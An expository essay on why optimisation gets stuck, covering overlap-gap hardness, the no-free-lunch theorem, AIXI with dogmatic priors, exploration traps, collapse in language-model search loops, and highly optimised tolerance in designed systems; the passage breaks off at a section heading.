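Because of the gap, no stable algorithm can always find a clique of 95 percent of the maximum size. An algorithm is stable if a small change to its input changes its output only slightly. Suppose one could, and we ran it repeatedly while redrawing a club's acquaintances at random, one pair at a time, until the whole club was new. The first and last cliques it found would have almost no members in common. Since its answer changes only a little at each stage, at some stage its clique would share about half of its members with the first one. But the gap also applies to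 cliques from different stages, so no such clique exists, and the algorithm must fail at some stage.

When it compares pairs of cliques, this argument works only for cliques above about 85 percent of the maximum size. Later researchers compared more than two solutions at a time and, in a closely related problem, extended the argument down to half the maximum size, which is the largest size the best known algorithms reach.

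The argument covers many kinds of algorithm. Gamarnik lists methods that decide each part of the answer from its immediate surroundings, methods based on low-degree polynomials, and some quantum algorithms. For certain problems from physics, the list also includes Langevin dynamics, a continuous form of gradient descent with added noise, when run for a time proportional to the problem's size. *Stable and Online Algorithms for Random Matrix Discrepancy* (2026) cites recent extensions to online algorithms, which must settle each part of an answer before seeing the rest of the input.

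Satisfiability problems have an even larger gap between the solutions that exist and those that programs can find. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (Gamarnik, 2025) reports that random problems with *K* variables in each clause have solutions up to about 2*ᴷ* ln 2 clauses per variable. The best known algorithms stop working at a ratio smaller by a factor of roughly *K*/log *K*. For large *K*, most of the solutions also break up into separate clusters at about this smaller ratio.

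An algorithm can still succeed by finding unusual solutions. In one version of the binary perceptron problem, the task is to choose a sign for each of *N* weights so that a set of random weighted sums all stay within a fixed range. Nearly every solution is isolated from all the others, yet message-passing algorithms seem to solve the problem when there are few sums. Gamarnik cites the explanation that they find the rare solutions that aren't isolated. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) is consistent with this explanation because its result concerns the isolated solutions.

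An overlap gap does not prove that a problem is hard for every algorithm. *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (Li and Schramm, 2024) shows that finding the shortest path between two points of a random graph also has the property. Two nearly shortest paths are either the same or almost entirely separate, so a stable algorithm cannot reliably find one. Ordinary route-finding programs solve the problem easily because they are not stable. If one road closes, they can switch to a completely different route. Similarly, Gaussian elimination could learn parity from error-free labels even though gradient descent could not.

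The proofs also don't always rule out algorithms that fail only occasionally. Li and Schramm found a stable-looking method, based on polynomials of modest degree, that almost always succeeds on the path problem. Other researchers soon strengthened the argument for several problems, including cliques, to rule out some methods with a moderate chance of success too. *The Quantum Overlap Gap Property and Algorithmic Hardness* (2026) suggests that an unstable algorithm would have to use a problem's structure in a fundamentally new way. Nobody has found such an algorithm for cliques in 50 years, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the problem is hard.

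### Why no search method is best for every problem

In 1997 Wolpert and Macready proved the "no free lunch" theorem for optimisation. If every way of assigning values to a finite set of options is equally likely, then all search methods that never test the same option twice do equally well on average after any given number of tests.

If each of nine positions in a row can have any whole-number height from 1 to 9, there are about 387 million possible landscapes. If all are equally likely, knowing the heights at positions 0 and 1 doesn't help predict the height at position 2. Any method that tests three different positions has a 29.8 percent chance of finding a 9, whether it climbs, jumps at random or heads downhill. A planner does no better if it has to work out each height with its model, because those calculations count as tests.

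The usual reply is that real problems are nothing like a random draw from all possible ones. On the toy row, neighbouring heights never differ by more than 3. Only 3.4 percent of the 387 million landscapes are that smooth, and climbing relies on this kind of regularity. Most real objectives have some of it. For example, a small change to a delivery route usually changes its length only a little.

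Most researchers think this reply is right, but part of the theorem's point still holds. If a method does better than average on smooth landscapes, it must do worse than average on the rest. Its advantage comes from an assumption about which problems it will meet. More computation does not show whether that assumption is correct, and some programs never collect the evidence needed to check it.

### The dogmatic prior

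*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an agent with unlimited computation that can keep a wrong belief forever. The agent, AIXI, is a mathematical ideal that Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't know how its environment works, so it starts with a prior that gives some weight to every environment a computer program could simulate. It updates these weights by Bayes's rule and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI is not computable, so no real computer could run it.

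Leike and Hutter construct a prior for any computable policy *π*, such as always pressing the left of two buttons, and any small positive number *ε*. This prior makes AIXI follow *π* for as long as an ordinary prior would give *π* a value above *ε*, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The construction adds a punishing world to the ordinary prior. As long as the agent follows *π*, this world behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts. If the agent departs from *π*, it receives zero reward from then on. The new prior gives the punishing world a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of *ε*/2. Normalised to sum to 1, these weights are 1/(1 + *ε*) and *ε*/(1 + *ε*).

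While the agent follows *π*, the punishing world and the ordinary prior assign the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes's rule leaves their weights unchanged, however long the agent continues. Only a departure from *π* could produce evidence against the punishing world.

If *ε* is 0.1, the ordinary prior has a weight of 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091, and the punishing world has the other 0.909. Departing has a value of 0 in the punishing world and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most 0.091. Staying has the same value, above 0.1, under both, so the agent stays. For example, if the left button gives a reward of 0.15 and the right button would give 1, the agent presses the left button forever.

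More computation cannot help, because AIXI already has unlimited computation and looks as far ahead as its rewards matter. It also learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, so its model is wrong only about actions it never takes. Even so, it can do worse than random guessing. If *π* predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong, AIXI with this prior earns an average of 1/3 per bit, while tossing a coin would earn 1/2.

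The theorem also makes it harder to say what a "more capable" agent is. Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by the reward an agent earns across all computable environments, with each environment weighted by a prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses its own prior. But an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum on a test with a different prior, and an agent that does nothing can get almost the top score if the test's prior is chosen to suit it.

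### Is the prior too contrived to matter?

Nobody would choose this prior on purpose, and Leike and Hutter call it unnatural. Their theorem shows that dogmatic priors exist, but it gives no reason to think they are common.

Nobody knows how to identify a safe prior. AIXI's prior depends on the choice of a programming language, because environments with shorter programs get more weight. Excluding languages that are hard to translate to and from an ordinary one may not rule out the dogmatic language. With *ε* = 0.1, an ordinary program needs at most four extra bits to run in the dogmatic language, and translating the other way takes little more than a description of the ordinary language, *π* and *ε*.

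Someone would also have to decide which language counts as ordinary. In 2010 Müller tried to derive a natural choice from how easily languages can simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. So the objection gives a good reason to expect a sensibly chosen prior to behave better, but no known result guarantees it.

### Giving up too early with a reasonable prior

An agent with an ordinary prior can also stop exploring too soon. In 1974 Rothschild studied a shop that must choose between two prices without knowing how well its goods will sell at either. He showed that even an owner who experiments optimally may settle on the worse price forever. Economists call this outcome incomplete learning, and they call the general problem the two-armed bandit.

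In a simple case, one slot machine pays a coin half of the time. A second machine pays either 80 percent or 20 percent of the time, and the player considers these equally likely. The player discounts later coins by a factor *γ* per step. The best strategy is to play the second machine until its losses exceed its wins by a certain number, and then switch to the first. The switch is permanent because the player learns nothing about the second machine by playing the first.

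| Discount factor *γ* | Excess losses before giving up | Chance of abandoning a good second machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 6.3% |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1.6% |
| 0.999 | 5 | 0.1% |

A more patient player makes this mistake less often, but the chance never reaches zero. The player reasons correctly that, after a run of losses, the second machine is probably bad and further tests would cost more on average than they are worth. This player gives up only after seeing some evidence, unlike AIXI with a dogmatic prior, which may never depart from *π*.

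### Ways to restore exploration

An optimistic agent acts as if the most favourable environment that still fits the evidence were the true one. In the two-button example, it would press the right button, because the ordinary prior includes worlds where doing so gives more reward. A reward of 1 would then rule out the punishing world. Sunehag and Hutter proved that such agents eventually act optimally when the number of candidate environments is finite. Even a large prior weight on the punishing world would not stop an optimistic agent from testing the button, because only evidence can rule out the more favourable worlds.

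In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. In the two-button example, about one draw in eleven comes from the ordinary prior, and the agent may then press the right button. In the slot machine example, a player whose losses exceed wins by two thinks there is a 1 in 17 chance that the second machine is good. With Thompson sampling, the player would still play that machine after about one draw in 17, and so could still find out if it is good. Leike (2016) proves in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that the value of Thompson sampling converges to the optimal value in stochastic environments.

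A third approach is to add exploration directly to a Bayesian agent, as Lattimore's BayesExp did in 2013. Its average shortfall from the optimal value tends to zero whatever prior it starts with. To get this guarantee, Leike and Hutter point out, BayesExp has to take exploratory actions even when it knows that they are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

### Traps with no way back

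Someone who refuses to eat unfamiliar mushrooms will never learn which ones are safe, but may live longer. The dogmatic agent's caution would likewise be sensible if the punishing world were real, and the agent can't find out whether it is without taking the risk.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.5 at every step and can open a door to a room that gives either 1 or 0 at every step. The discount factor is 0.99. If the door opens from both sides, entering is worthwhile when the chance of a good room is above about 1 percent, because the agent can leave a bad room after losing only one step's reward. If the door locks behind the agent, the chance must be above 50 percent. An agent that explores everything enters regardless of the odds.

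Small risks also add up. If each new experiment has a 0.1 percent chance of leading into a trap, an agent has about a 37 percent chance of avoiding traps through 1,000 experiments and less than a 1 percent chance through 5,000.

Guarantees for exploring agents can hold even when exploration does irreversible harm, because they compare an agent's future reward with the best it could earn from its current position. In a trap where the reward is always zero, every policy is optimal, so an agent that fell into the trap at the start still meets the standard. Regret is stricter because it counts all the reward an agent has lost compared with following the best policy from the start. Leike proves that regret under Thompson sampling grows more slowly than time, but only under the added assumption that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

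Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to become asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated, with probability 1. The guarantee requires the agent to keep testing actions that might be better, and some of those tests can be fatal.

Planning avoids this danger only if the model already includes the trap. The planner FF can start again after entering a dead end because it has made its moves only inside its model. An agent acting in an unknown environment cannot start again. If nothing in its experience bears on where an untried action leads, it cannot find out by computing more or looking further ahead, so it needs information from a source other than its own trials.

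Cohen, Catt and Hutter therefore designed an agent that learns from a mentor. It explores by letting the mentor act, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen and Hutter separately proposed a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst of the world models it finds plausible and asks the mentor when its prospects look poor. That pessimism can make unprecedented events, including disasters, as unlikely as the designer wants. Both agents are guaranteed to eventually perform at least about as well as their mentors, but they are not guaranteed to find better options that the mentors never try.

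## Language models as optimisers

A large language model brings outside information to a search because it has learned from a vast amount of human-written text and code. It can suggest a well-known algorithm that random changes would almost never produce. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to search for better programs, molecules and mathematical constructions. Several studies from 2026 examined how often these searches get stuck and why.

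### A search loop built around a language model

The user supplies a task, a simple starting candidate and a program that scores candidates. At each step, the model receives a prompt containing the task and some earlier candidates with their scores, and tries to write a better one. The program scores the new candidate, and the system stores the result so that good candidates can appear in later prompts. The model's weights usually stay fixed. Google DeepMind introduced this design with FunSearch in 2023 and extended it with AlphaEvolve in 2025. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve are open-source systems of the same type.

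These systems differ mainly in which earlier candidates they show the model. A greedy version always builds on the best candidate so far. An island version keeps several separate populations and occasionally copies good candidates between them.

Because a language model can rewrite a whole program in one answer, every program it could write is a neighbour of the current one. By the strict definition, the loop therefore has no local optima except global ones. In practice, progress depends on how likely the model is to propose something better. If a better design has a one in 100,000 chance of appearing in each answer, a run of 500 answers has about a 0.5 percent chance of finding it, and the run will almost certainly look stuck. The probabilities also depend on the prompt, so early candidates included in it can make other designs less likely to appear later.

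### Candidates and design principles

*An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (Ran, Jia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a candidate from the design principle behind it. A candidate is one concrete solution, such as a GPU kernel (a small program for a graphics processor). A principle is the idea that a family of candidates shares. For example, one principle for kernels that process a long list of stored data is to split the list into blocks, process them in parallel and merge the results. Another is to pad the data into one large matrix multiplication. Dozens of different kernels can follow either principle.

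They write the chance that the next candidate is *x*, given the history *H*, as a sum over principles *p*:

P(*x* | *H*) = Σ P(*p* | *H*) P(*x* | *p*, *H*).

In principle-level search collapse, the first factor concentrates on a few principles and stops changing, while the second factor can still produce new candidates. The run may even keep making small improvements.

Their test for collapse has three conditions: the run must end well short of a reference solution known to be attainable, its best candidates must have narrowed to a few principles, and it must have reached a plateau with at least 30 percent of its budget unused. A run that meets all three has "strong support" for collapse. A run that ends far from the reference but has only partial evidence for the other two conditions usually has "limited support". If the run ends close to the reference, the test does not establish collapse,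 however narrow the search.

They measure narrowing with an effective count, exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where each *p* is now the share of the best candidates that follow one principle. If 50 candidates divide evenly between two principles, the effective count is 2. If they divide 49 to 1, the shares are 0.98 and 0.02, the exponent is about 0.098, and the effective count is about 1.1. A plain count would give 2 in both cases.

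Ran and colleagues applied the test in three domains. The first is designing molecules that combine five properties, where a molecule's scaffold, the ring structure at its core, stands in for the principle. The second is picking a few nodes whose average state tracks that of the whole network. The third is speeding up GPU kernels. The runs had 5,000 evaluations for molecules, 10,850 for the main network, which has 217 nodes, and 200 for each kernel task.

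The next table gives the verdicts, leaving out the control tasks. The kernel row follows by subtraction from their totals.

| Domain | Runs assessed | Strong support | Limited support | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 40 | 23 | 13 | 4 |
| Network nodes | 25 | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| GPU kernels | 96 | 53 | 18 | 25 |
| All | 161 | 89 (55.3%) | 37 (23.0%) | 35 (21.7%) |

Altogether, 78.3 percent of the runs had at least limited support. The narrowing was often extreme. With the four main models, the average number of effective scaffolds among the 50 best molecules fell from about 40 early on to between 1.2 and 2.6 at the end. The molecules remained moderately varied by a standard chemical measure, so a researcher who checked only that measure could have missed the narrowing. In one network run, the notes that the loop saved for later prompts included the rule "keep 143 fixed",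 which refers to node 143.

### Two controls, and doubts about the reference

In two control tasks, the searches narrowed because they had found good solutions, so the narrowing did no harm. In one, the search picks four dolphins from a network of 62, and a computer can check all 557,845 possible choices. Every method's average error ended within about 5 percent of the optimum. The other task uses a simple kernel called RMSNorm. All 25 runs ended with a kernel more than twice as fast as the expert's version, and 24 of them had at most two effective principles.

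The controls show that the test's result depends heavily on the gap to the reference, and some references are hard to match. For molecules and the main network, the reference is the best result of 100 earlier runs, so most single runs would fall short of it even if nothing had gone wrong with the search. Ran and colleagues leave some margin for molecules, counting the gap as large only when a run scores below 4.3, compared with 4.699 for the best known molecule. The thresholds still affect the totals. In a check on 82 kernel runs, raising the required unspent budget from 20 to 50 percent reduced the number with strong support from 55 to 36.

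### How a run abandons a new principle

The first candidate based on a new principle is often poor, and the loop then tends to drop the principle. Ran and colleagues tracked 186 times that a kernel run tried a new principle. When the first kernel was faster than the run's best so far, the run typically produced 59 more kernels of that type. It typically produced 5 more when the first kernel was up to twice as slow as the best, and 1 more when it was slower than that. Similarly, the selection rule discarded a solution at position 5 of the toy row, although a simple climb led from there to the top.

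Some runs did persist after a slow first attempt. The principle behind the expert's kernel appeared 18 times, and in 16 of those cases the first attempt was slower than the run's best. The principle still produced the fastest kernel in 11 of the 18 cases. These figures are correlations, and a poor first kernel can also indicate a poor principle.

A system that tracks principles explicitly can have the same problem. PiEvo keeps a list of principles and revises it when results differ from the predictions of a statistical model. If a direction performs badly and the model predicts that it will, nothing triggers a revision. The agent with the dogmatic prior in the previous section was similar, because it also predicted the results of its own policy correctly. In one PiEvo run on molecules, 90 percent of the last 1,000 proposals followed a single strategy, building large rings, and the score stalled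 at 3.898. The molecules had many different scaffolds, so counting scaffolds alone would not have revealed this narrowing.

### Adding variety, or supplying the principle

Ran and colleagues tried several ways of adding variety to the molecular search from the start. The table compares these methods with unmodified runs of the four main models. The last two rows come from other models, so they are less comparable.

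| Change | Runs | Strong support | Any support | Mean best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 16 | 19 | 4.03 |
| Some proposals ignore earlier candidates | 20 | 14 | 17 | 4.05 |
| Higher sampling temperature | 15 | 8 | 11 | 4.09 |
| Web search | 20 | 9 | 13 | 4.11 |
| Two models take part | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.17 |
| Several models plus reinforcement learning | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4.29 |

The paper describes the benefits of added variety as limited and inconsistent. Added variety probably did reduce collapse, since 73.8 percent of the 65 modified runs showed some evidence of it, compared with 95 percent of the unmodified molecular runs. Strong evidence appeared in 53.8 percent of the modified runs. Both figures for the modified runs are close to those for all three domains together, but the unmodified molecular runs are a fairer comparison. Only four of the modified runs scored above 4.6, so added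 variety rarely led to excellent molecules.

They also gave the model a principle behind the reference solution, but not the solution itself. The effect depended heavily on the model. When the hint arrived 40 percent of the way through the molecular search, the average best score rose from 4.00 to 4.70 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 3.98 to 4.49 with Claude Sonnet 5, but fell slightly with GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5. With the hint, DeepSeek matched the best known score in all five runs, so it could develop the principle but had not found it unaided. On the main network, the hint cut the average error by about half with Qwen3.5 but did not help Sonnet.

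For kernels, giving the model the principle at the start made 14 of 46 runs faster and 21 slower. A vague warning that the search might have settled too early made 28 of 48 runs faster and 12 slower. A model may understand a better design and still write a slow version of it. An open problem also has no reference solution to take a hint from.

### Repeated rewriting without a score

In the loop, either the model or the selection of high scorers could cause narrowing. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection to examine the model's effect. They gave a model a short program for controlling an agent on a grid, asked for a changed version, and repeated this with each new version for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program, whatever it did.

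They counted distinct programs and distinct "skeletons", which keep a program's structure but ignore details such as whether it turns left or right. For comparison, they ran chains with a classical mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with random code.

The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, which gave 150 chains. In 87 percent of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons in 300 steps, so over 93 percent of its changes returned to a skeleton it had already used. The median was about 10 skeletons, while classical mutation averaged 143. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs.

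The number of skeletons depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" produced an average of 140 skeletons, about the same as classical mutation, while "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" produced 1.7. The low count may therefore be partly due to the instruction, since a small change need not alter a program's structure. The model was also given only the current program, so it could not detect repeats.

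Models differed just as much. A smaller test ran one chain for each combination of seven model versions and four instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs, all with the same skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on produced up to 225 skeletons, more than classical mutation did.

These chains had no objective, so none of them was at a local optimum. They show that a model can narrow a search without selection, but not that random mutation searches better. Gurkan and colleagues did not test what any of the programs did, and many of the new programs produced by random mutation may be useless.

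### When earlier attempts mislead the model

The loop shows the model its earlier attempts to help it improve, but they can also make a good answer less likely. Lu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents*, explain this with Bayes's rule. If *A* is the best algorithm and *E* is the extra material in the prompt, then

P(*A* | task, *E*) / P(*A* | task) = P(*E* | task, *A*) / P(*E* | task).

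Suppose the model finds *A* in 2 percent of its answers when the prompt contains only the task. If the extra material is one tenth as likely to appear with *A* as it is in general, adding that material lowers the chance of finding *A* to 0.2 percent. The model's next answers will then tend to contain the same mistakes, and the loop will add them to later prompts.

Lu and colleagues ran OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve with a small model, Qwen3-8B, on tasks that require specialised knowledge, such as tuning a program that lays out computer chips. Both systems did worse than sampling the same model directly. The researchers offer misleading context as a possible explanation, but they have not ruled out other causes.

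Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *PACEvolve* after more than 200 experiments. As a run continues, failed attempts fill the prompt, and the model keeps proposing variations on them. On a task of recovering an equation from data, runs that did not find a good solution in the first few steps usually never found one. Results depended heavily on luck. In ten OpenEvolve runs with the same settings, the largest final error was more than 1,000 times the smallest.

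To remedy this, Yan and colleagues' program discards part of the run when progress slows. It measures each improvement as a share of the remaining distance to a target. If the target is zero, a fall in error from 0.10 to 0.05 counts as 50 percent, and so does a fall from 0.0010 to 0.0005. When a running average of this share drops too low, the program returns to an earlier point in the run, usually near the beginning, and deletes everything after it from the prompt. Yan and colleagues report better results than existing systems on equation discovery, kernel design and a task of speeding up language-model training. The method needs a target value, which is easy to choose for an error but harder for an open problem.

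Lu and colleagues instead train the model on the best and most varied algorithms it has produced. They hope that learning one good algorithm will also make similar, better ones more likely. Suppose training raises one algorithm's log-probability by *ε*, and a neighbouring algorithm's log-probability is within *δ* of the first's both before and after training. The neighbour's then rises by at least *ε* − 2*δ*. With *ε* = 1 and *δ* = 0.2, the neighbour becomes at least 1.8 times as likely.

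A small model trained on four chips beat GPT-5.5 on those chips and did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on twelve others. The result shows that a model can learn to escape some plateaus, but the argument does not establish that a chain of similar algorithms leads to the best one.

### Dividing calls between runs and experiments

In *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, Xing, He and colleagues (2026) ran greedy searches on three geometry problems, including circle packing and placing eleven points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. They repeated a search of 512 successive calls to Qwen3-8B ten times with identical settings. Every run did well on circle packing, but on the other two problems some runs did well while others stalled early at low scores.

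Each problem may have one good family of algorithms, and a run's success may depend on whether the model happens to propose it. For circle packing, the model usually discovered by itself that it could call a standard optimisation library. When the model rarely proposes the good family, several parallel runs make it more likely that at least one will find it.

They therefore divided the 512 calls between ten parallel runs. On the triangle problem, where a score of 1 matches the best published solution, a single greedy run averaged 0.68. Choosing at random which of the ten runs to continue at each step raised the average to 0.72. Using Thompson sampling to favour promising runs raised it to 0.87, although the standard error was 0.17. All three methods used the same model, prompt and number of calls. Using too many parallel runs also gave poor results, because each run had too few calls to develop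 its idea.

Another remedy is to give the model better information at each step. In the usual loop, the model's only evidence of how a program behaves is its score. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write and run up to ten experiments before submitting each candidate, and compares this with an otherwise identical system in which the model cannot run experiments.

The task was to find good rules for packing items into bins and for scheduling jobs in a workshop. The scoring cases were hidden, so the model had to invent its own test cases. With each of three language models, the version that ran experiments produced better programs on average than the version without them, both on the hidden cases and on new ones. It also needed far fewer scored submissions to match the other version's final quality. On twelve equation-discovery problems, it recovered more of the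 true equations. Peng and colleagues did not measure whether experiments broadened the searches, so the gain may come from developing each idea better.

### Results on open problems

A search loop that usually gets stuck can still make discoveries. Xing and colleagues note that only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs were reported as successful, or about one in 35. A study that judged each run separately would find a 97 percent failure rate, but the project as a whole would still satisfy a mathematician who wants one new construction.

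AlphaEvolve's developers tested it on more than 50 open mathematical problems in 2025. They reported that it matched the best known result in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied recursively.

Language models have also tried to solve open problems by writing proofs, without a score to optimise. In early 2026, Feng and colleagues reported running a system based on Google's Gemini on 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and listed as open. It settled 13 of them, 5 with apparently new solutions and 8 by finding solutions already in the literature.

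These results show that language models can go beyond what people already know. We can't tell from them how often a search gets stuck, because most developers report only their best run. The size of a run also varies enormously. Xing and colleagues cite figures ranging from about 150 calls for ShinkaEvolve to 204,800 candidates for ThetaEvolve, so a success at one size is weak evidence about the chances at another.

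### Reinforcement learning and the range of solutions

Developers improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can verify. Researchers disagree about whether this training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. The answer matters for search loops because they sample the model hundreds or thousands of times and may need only one unusual idea.

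Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning mainly improves reliability. They measured pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. The trained models did better with one answer, but the original models did better with many. Suppose, for example, that the original model solves problem A 30 percent of the time and problem B 2 percent of the time, while the trained model solves A 95 percent of the time and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the average pass@*k* is 47.5 percent for the trained model and 16 percent for the original. With 100 attempts, it is 50 percent for the trained model and 93 percent for the original.

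Wen and colleagues replied that pass@*k* counts lucky answers, because a model given enough attempts can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers whose reasoning another model judged correct, the trained model stayed ahead of the original on several mathematics tests. Liu and colleagues trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original did not solve in any sample.

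These findings can all be true, because the studies used different training and different measures of success. Almost any model gives some tiny probability to every possible answer, so what it "can" reach is clear only for a stated number of attempts. The dispute also concerns single questions with known answers, and it is uncertain whether the results carry over to a loop that shows the model its own earlier work.

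### Comparing stronger and weaker models

Ran and colleagues ran the same search system with several models, which allows a rough comparison. GPT-4o is the oldest of them.

| Model | Mean best molecular score | Share of proposals that were new | Effective scaffolds at the end | Kernel runs with strong support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.19 | 83% | 1.06 | 1 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.05 | 33% | 1.91 | 17 of 20 |
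| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.98 | 12% | 2.58 | 6 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.00 | 31% | 1.24 | 10 of 20 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.09 | 34% | 1.76 | 15 of 20 |

On molecules, GPT-4o had the highest average score and the least repetition, but its best molecules were the least varied of any model's. On kernels, it did far worse than the newer models. Only 2 of its 20 runs produced the required 20 working kernels, and on one task its best kernels were on average more than 2,700 times slower than the expert's. Ran and colleagues suggest that later training may make some newer models more conservative, but the models also differ in size, data and other ways, so the cause cannot be determined from this comparison.

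All four newer models ended with about one effective principle on every kernel task. Sonnet had the fewest runs classed as collapsed among them, but often because its kernels were fast, and on one task they beat the expert's. Its skill reduced the performance lost to narrowing, but not how often narrowing happened. The three-part test cannot separate these effects, because any improvement that closes the gap to the reference also means the run is no longer classed as collapsed.

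The results of Xing and colleagues raise a similar difficulty, because larger models did better for a given number of calls but also used more computation per call. For the same total computation, the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 performed almost equally on one of the geometry problems. On the triangle problem, the weaker Llama-3.1-8B produced no valid solution in some systems, and no way of dividing the calls made up for that.

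The closest thing to a controlled comparison is running the same model with and without extra reasoning. Gurkan and colleagues found that reasoning increased variety in both models they tested. Ran and colleagues found that it raised Sonnet's share of new molecules from 12 to 20 percent, but the average best score stayed at about 3.97 and all five runs showed strong evidence of collapse. Extra reasoning is only one way models become more capable, and most of these loops ran on small or mid-range models. To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would need to run different models many times with the same prompts, scoring program and computing budget, and measure narrowing independently of the final result's quality.

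## Why a design optimised for expected conditions can fail under others

The searches described so far look for a better value of a fixed objective under fixed conditions. An engineer who finds an excellent design this way still needs to know how it will perform when conditions change. Physicists, control theorists and specialists in linear programming have all found cases where performance drops severely, and in many of these cases a slightly different design would have avoided the drop.

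### Firebreaks and rare sparks

*Highly optimized tolerance* (Carlson and Doyle, 1999) is the best-known general account of the link between optimisation and fragility. Carlson and Doyle argue that systems tuned by engineers or natural selection to perform well despite an expected hazard cope well with that hazard but are extremely sensitive to design flaws and to disturbances that nobody planned for. They call this combination highly optimised tolerance, or HOT.

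Carlson and Doyle's main example is a simplified forest. In a shorter paper, also called *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, they use a grid of 32 × 32 sites, each of which holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on the grid. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it by a chain of neighbouring trees. The yield is the share of sites that still hold trees afterwards, averaged over the places where the spark might land.

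If a planter fills sites at random on a very large grid, adding trees raises the yield only until about 59 percent of the sites hold trees. Beyond that density, a connected mass of trees stretches across the forest and one spark can burn much of it. The best yield from random planting is therefore about 0.59. When 95 percent of the sites hold trees, nearly all the trees are connected and the yield is about 0.05.

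A designer can do much better by leaving lines of empty sites as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle made sparks far more likely near one corner and added trees one at a time, always at the site that gave the highest expected yield. This simple local search reached yields above 0.9. It produced forests with small patches where sparks were likely and large patches where sparks were rare, because a firebreak takes up land that could hold trees and is worth having only where it will probably stop a fire. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000) varied the amount of design and found that even a little is enough to produce such forests.

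Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out the best patch size exactly. Suppose sparks arrive with probability *p* per unit area in some part of the forest, and the patches there have area *s*. A spark burns a whole patch, so the expected loss per unit area is *ps*. Firebreaks take up a share of the land proportional to 1/√*s*, because a larger patch has less boundary for its area. The designer therefore minimises

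*ps* + *k*/√*s*,

where *k* depends on the width of the firebreaks. The best *s* is proportional to *p* raised to the power −2/3. Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the patches should be 100 times as large.

As a result, the rarest fires are the largest. Newman and colleagues show that if sparks follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the probability of a fire larger than *s* is proportional to *s* raised to the power −3/2. Under this power law, fires larger than 10*s* are about 32 times as rare as fires larger than *s*. If fire sizes themselves followed a bell curve, very large fires would practically never happen.

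The designed forest has two weaknesses that a random one lacks. First, a single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire through to the next patch. Second, its layout, unlike a random forest's, is matched to where sparks are expected to fall. If sparks start to fall evenly across the forest, each patch burns with a probability proportional to its area, so the largest patches become the most likely to burn.

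Whether the designed forest then counts as a failure depends on what it is compared with. If trees cover 95 percent of the sites and firebreaks divide them into only two equal patches, one spark that is equally likely to land anywhere leaves a yield of about 0.5. That is less than sparse random planting, which yields up to 0.59, but ten times the yield of random planting at the same density.

### How far the forest model applies

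Carlson and Doyle stress that their model does not represent any specific system. It also doesn't match the sizes of real forest fires very well. According to Newman and colleagues, a fire ten times as large is about three times as rare in reality, but 32 times as rare in the model. Many processes that involve no design also produce power laws, so a power law in accident records is weak evidence that optimisation caused the accidents. Carlson and Doyle call power laws the least important feature of HOT systems.

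They suggest looking instead for radical changes in behaviour after small rearrangements. One of their examples is water in a pipe. Flow in a straight, smooth pipe can stay orderly at Reynolds numbers (a measure that rises with speed) more than a hundred times those at which it turns turbulent in a rough, twisting pipe. At the same pressure, the smooth pipe carries much more water, but slight vibrations or roughness in its wall can make the flow turbulent. They see a similar pattern in computer networks, which can lose a router without much harm but are very sensitive to software bugs.

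*A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms* (Nayak, Salim and colleagues, 2008) tests which mechanisms in three computer models of the cell cycle are most sensitive to changes in the models' parameters. It reports that fragile mechanisms are targets of drugs in clinical cancer trials. This fits the idea that cells are robust in some ways and fragile in others, although it doesn't show that optimisation made them so.

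### Two events and a fixed budget

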